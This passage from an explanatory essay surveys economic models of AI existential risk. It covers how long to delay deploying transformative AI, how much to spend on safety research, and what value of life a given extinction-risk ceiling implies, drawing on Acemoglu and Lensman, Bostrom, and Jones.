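They also argue, without relying on this number, that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Even if everyone used the same formula, the people in charge might enter a lower φ than the public would.

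### When waiting makes AI safer

So far the choice has been between AI now and no AI ever. People can also wait, which gives researchers time to reduce the risk but delays the benefits.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In its example, there is a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then couldn't switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. By Bayes's rule, the chance of an eventual disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

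The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the faster-growth case because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology, which they call a simplification. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less when they hold back. The assumption fits an AI takeover especially badly, because a decade without one, before anyone has built a system capable of it, is little evidence of what such a system would do. In their model, people also survive the disaster and can change course.

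The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting has a large cost of its own. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises their life expectancy if

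(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Discounting matters a great deal too. With constant yearly death rates and a discount rate of 3%, the 97% falls to about 44%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. For most inputs, he finds that the best delay is at most a few years, and he favors moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A simplified version shows what drives the timing. Suppose the aim is the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Other causes of death have a yearly rate m, and research reduces the risk from AI at a yearly rate k. Waiting pays until the AI risk has fallen to

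δ = m / (m + k).

For people with 40 years left, m is 2.5%. Humanity as a whole doesn't die of old age, so for its survival m is only the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The table assumes 0.01% for this and starts from an AI risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Existing people: risk at launch | Existing people: wait | Humanity: risk at launch | Humanity: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
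| 1% | 50% | None | 1% | 391 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 0.09% | 59 years |
| 50% | 3.5% | 4 years | 0.01% | 12 years |

For existing people, the best wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace, as Bostrom also finds. If research is very slow, they would die before it helped, and if it is very fast, they don't need to wait long. For humanity as a whole, slow progress is a reason to wait for centuries. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish actors should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity.

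The main objection to Bostrom's result is therefore that it leaves out everyone not yet born. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he acknowledges that he did not analyze risks to humanity's future and that a full judgment would have to include such factors. The result also assumes that only superintelligence can greatly extend lives. If ordinary medicine reduced the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 0.5%, the wait in the middle row would grow from 9 to 23 years.

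These calculations are also easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of Jones's work, included a table of optimal pauses. In August 2025, its author reported that the code had found local optima instead of global ones, and that a pause is optimal in some cases when the code is corrected.

### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with a rough estimate that, at $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of output.

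In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years. He assumes that research can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output on it would remove a quarter. Counting only people alive today, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million runs with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% but is zero in a third of them. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% a year can be justified in most scenarios.

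The baseline result in the March 2025 draft is inconsistent with its inputs. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because the draft measures spending in units of ten years' output but the value of life in units of one year's consumption. With consistent units, even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit in the baseline case.

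This is not an argument against safety research in general. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, the same spending would remove ten times as much risk, worth about $330,000 per person. The first research projects may also be far more productive than Jones assumes. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, so many cheap ways to reduce it may have remained. But whether large spending is worthwhile depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

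### Weaker evidence than in climate economics

As in climate economics, the result depends on a few disputed inputs: φ, the value of life, the discount rate and the effect on mortality. Changing them can move the acceptable risk from almost zero to over 90%.

Climate economists can study harvests and deaths in hot years, but AI researchers have no record of damage to study. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from past cases. The loss may also be total, leaving no one to correct the policy afterwards. Jones avoids the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's theorem by giving extinction a finite cost, but he has to infer that cost from how people value small risks to their own lives.

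The benefits are about as uncertain as the harm. In climate policy, the benefit of emitting more is mainly the money saved on clean technology such as wind turbines, which engineers can estimate. In the AI models, outcomes with the new technology range from 2.6% annual growth to infinite consumption, and from today's lifespans to 1,400 years. Jones adds that the benefits and the harm are linked, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also most likely to threaten survival. An analyst who counts on 10% growth therefore can't dismiss the risk of extinction.

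### The valuation behind a ceiling

With inputs this uncertain, a calculated cut-off is a poor basis for a legal limit. The calculation is more useful in reverse. Just as a limit on warming has a shadow price, a ceiling on extinction risk implies a value for a year of life. In the one-period illustration, with φ at 2 and a 55-fold gain, that value is

v = 0.98 × (1/δ − 1).

With logarithmic utility, the 0.98 becomes 4.0. The table gives the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, at which each ceiling would be the break-even point:

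| Ceiling on total extinction risk | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 36 | 8.8 |
| 1% | 397 | 97 |
| One in a million | 4 million | 980,000 |

The first row is the combined risk in the AI Futures Project's example of a 1% monthly ceiling. The comparison is rough because that ceiling also covers a permanent loss of human control. With φ at 2, accepting this 42% risk would mean valuing a year of life at less than a quarter of what American safety policy implies. A 1% ceiling on the combined risk implies about $3.9 million for a year of life, and a ceiling of one in a million implies about $39 billion.

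A supporter of the strictest ceiling can reject the $39 billion figure. She may expect much smaller benefits from AI, or think it is wrong to risk other people's lives without their consent, whatever the gain. Her opponents can't tell from the table which view she holds, but they can use it to see which assumption they need to ask her about.

She may also expect the risk to fall. For someone with 40 years to live, φ at 2 and the usual value of life of six, launching AI now at a 14% risk gives an expected welfare of about 240, the same as never launching it. Waiting ten years and launching at a 1% risk gives about 267. A 1% ceiling can therefore be sensible at an ordinary value of life, if ten years of research would bring the risk down that far.
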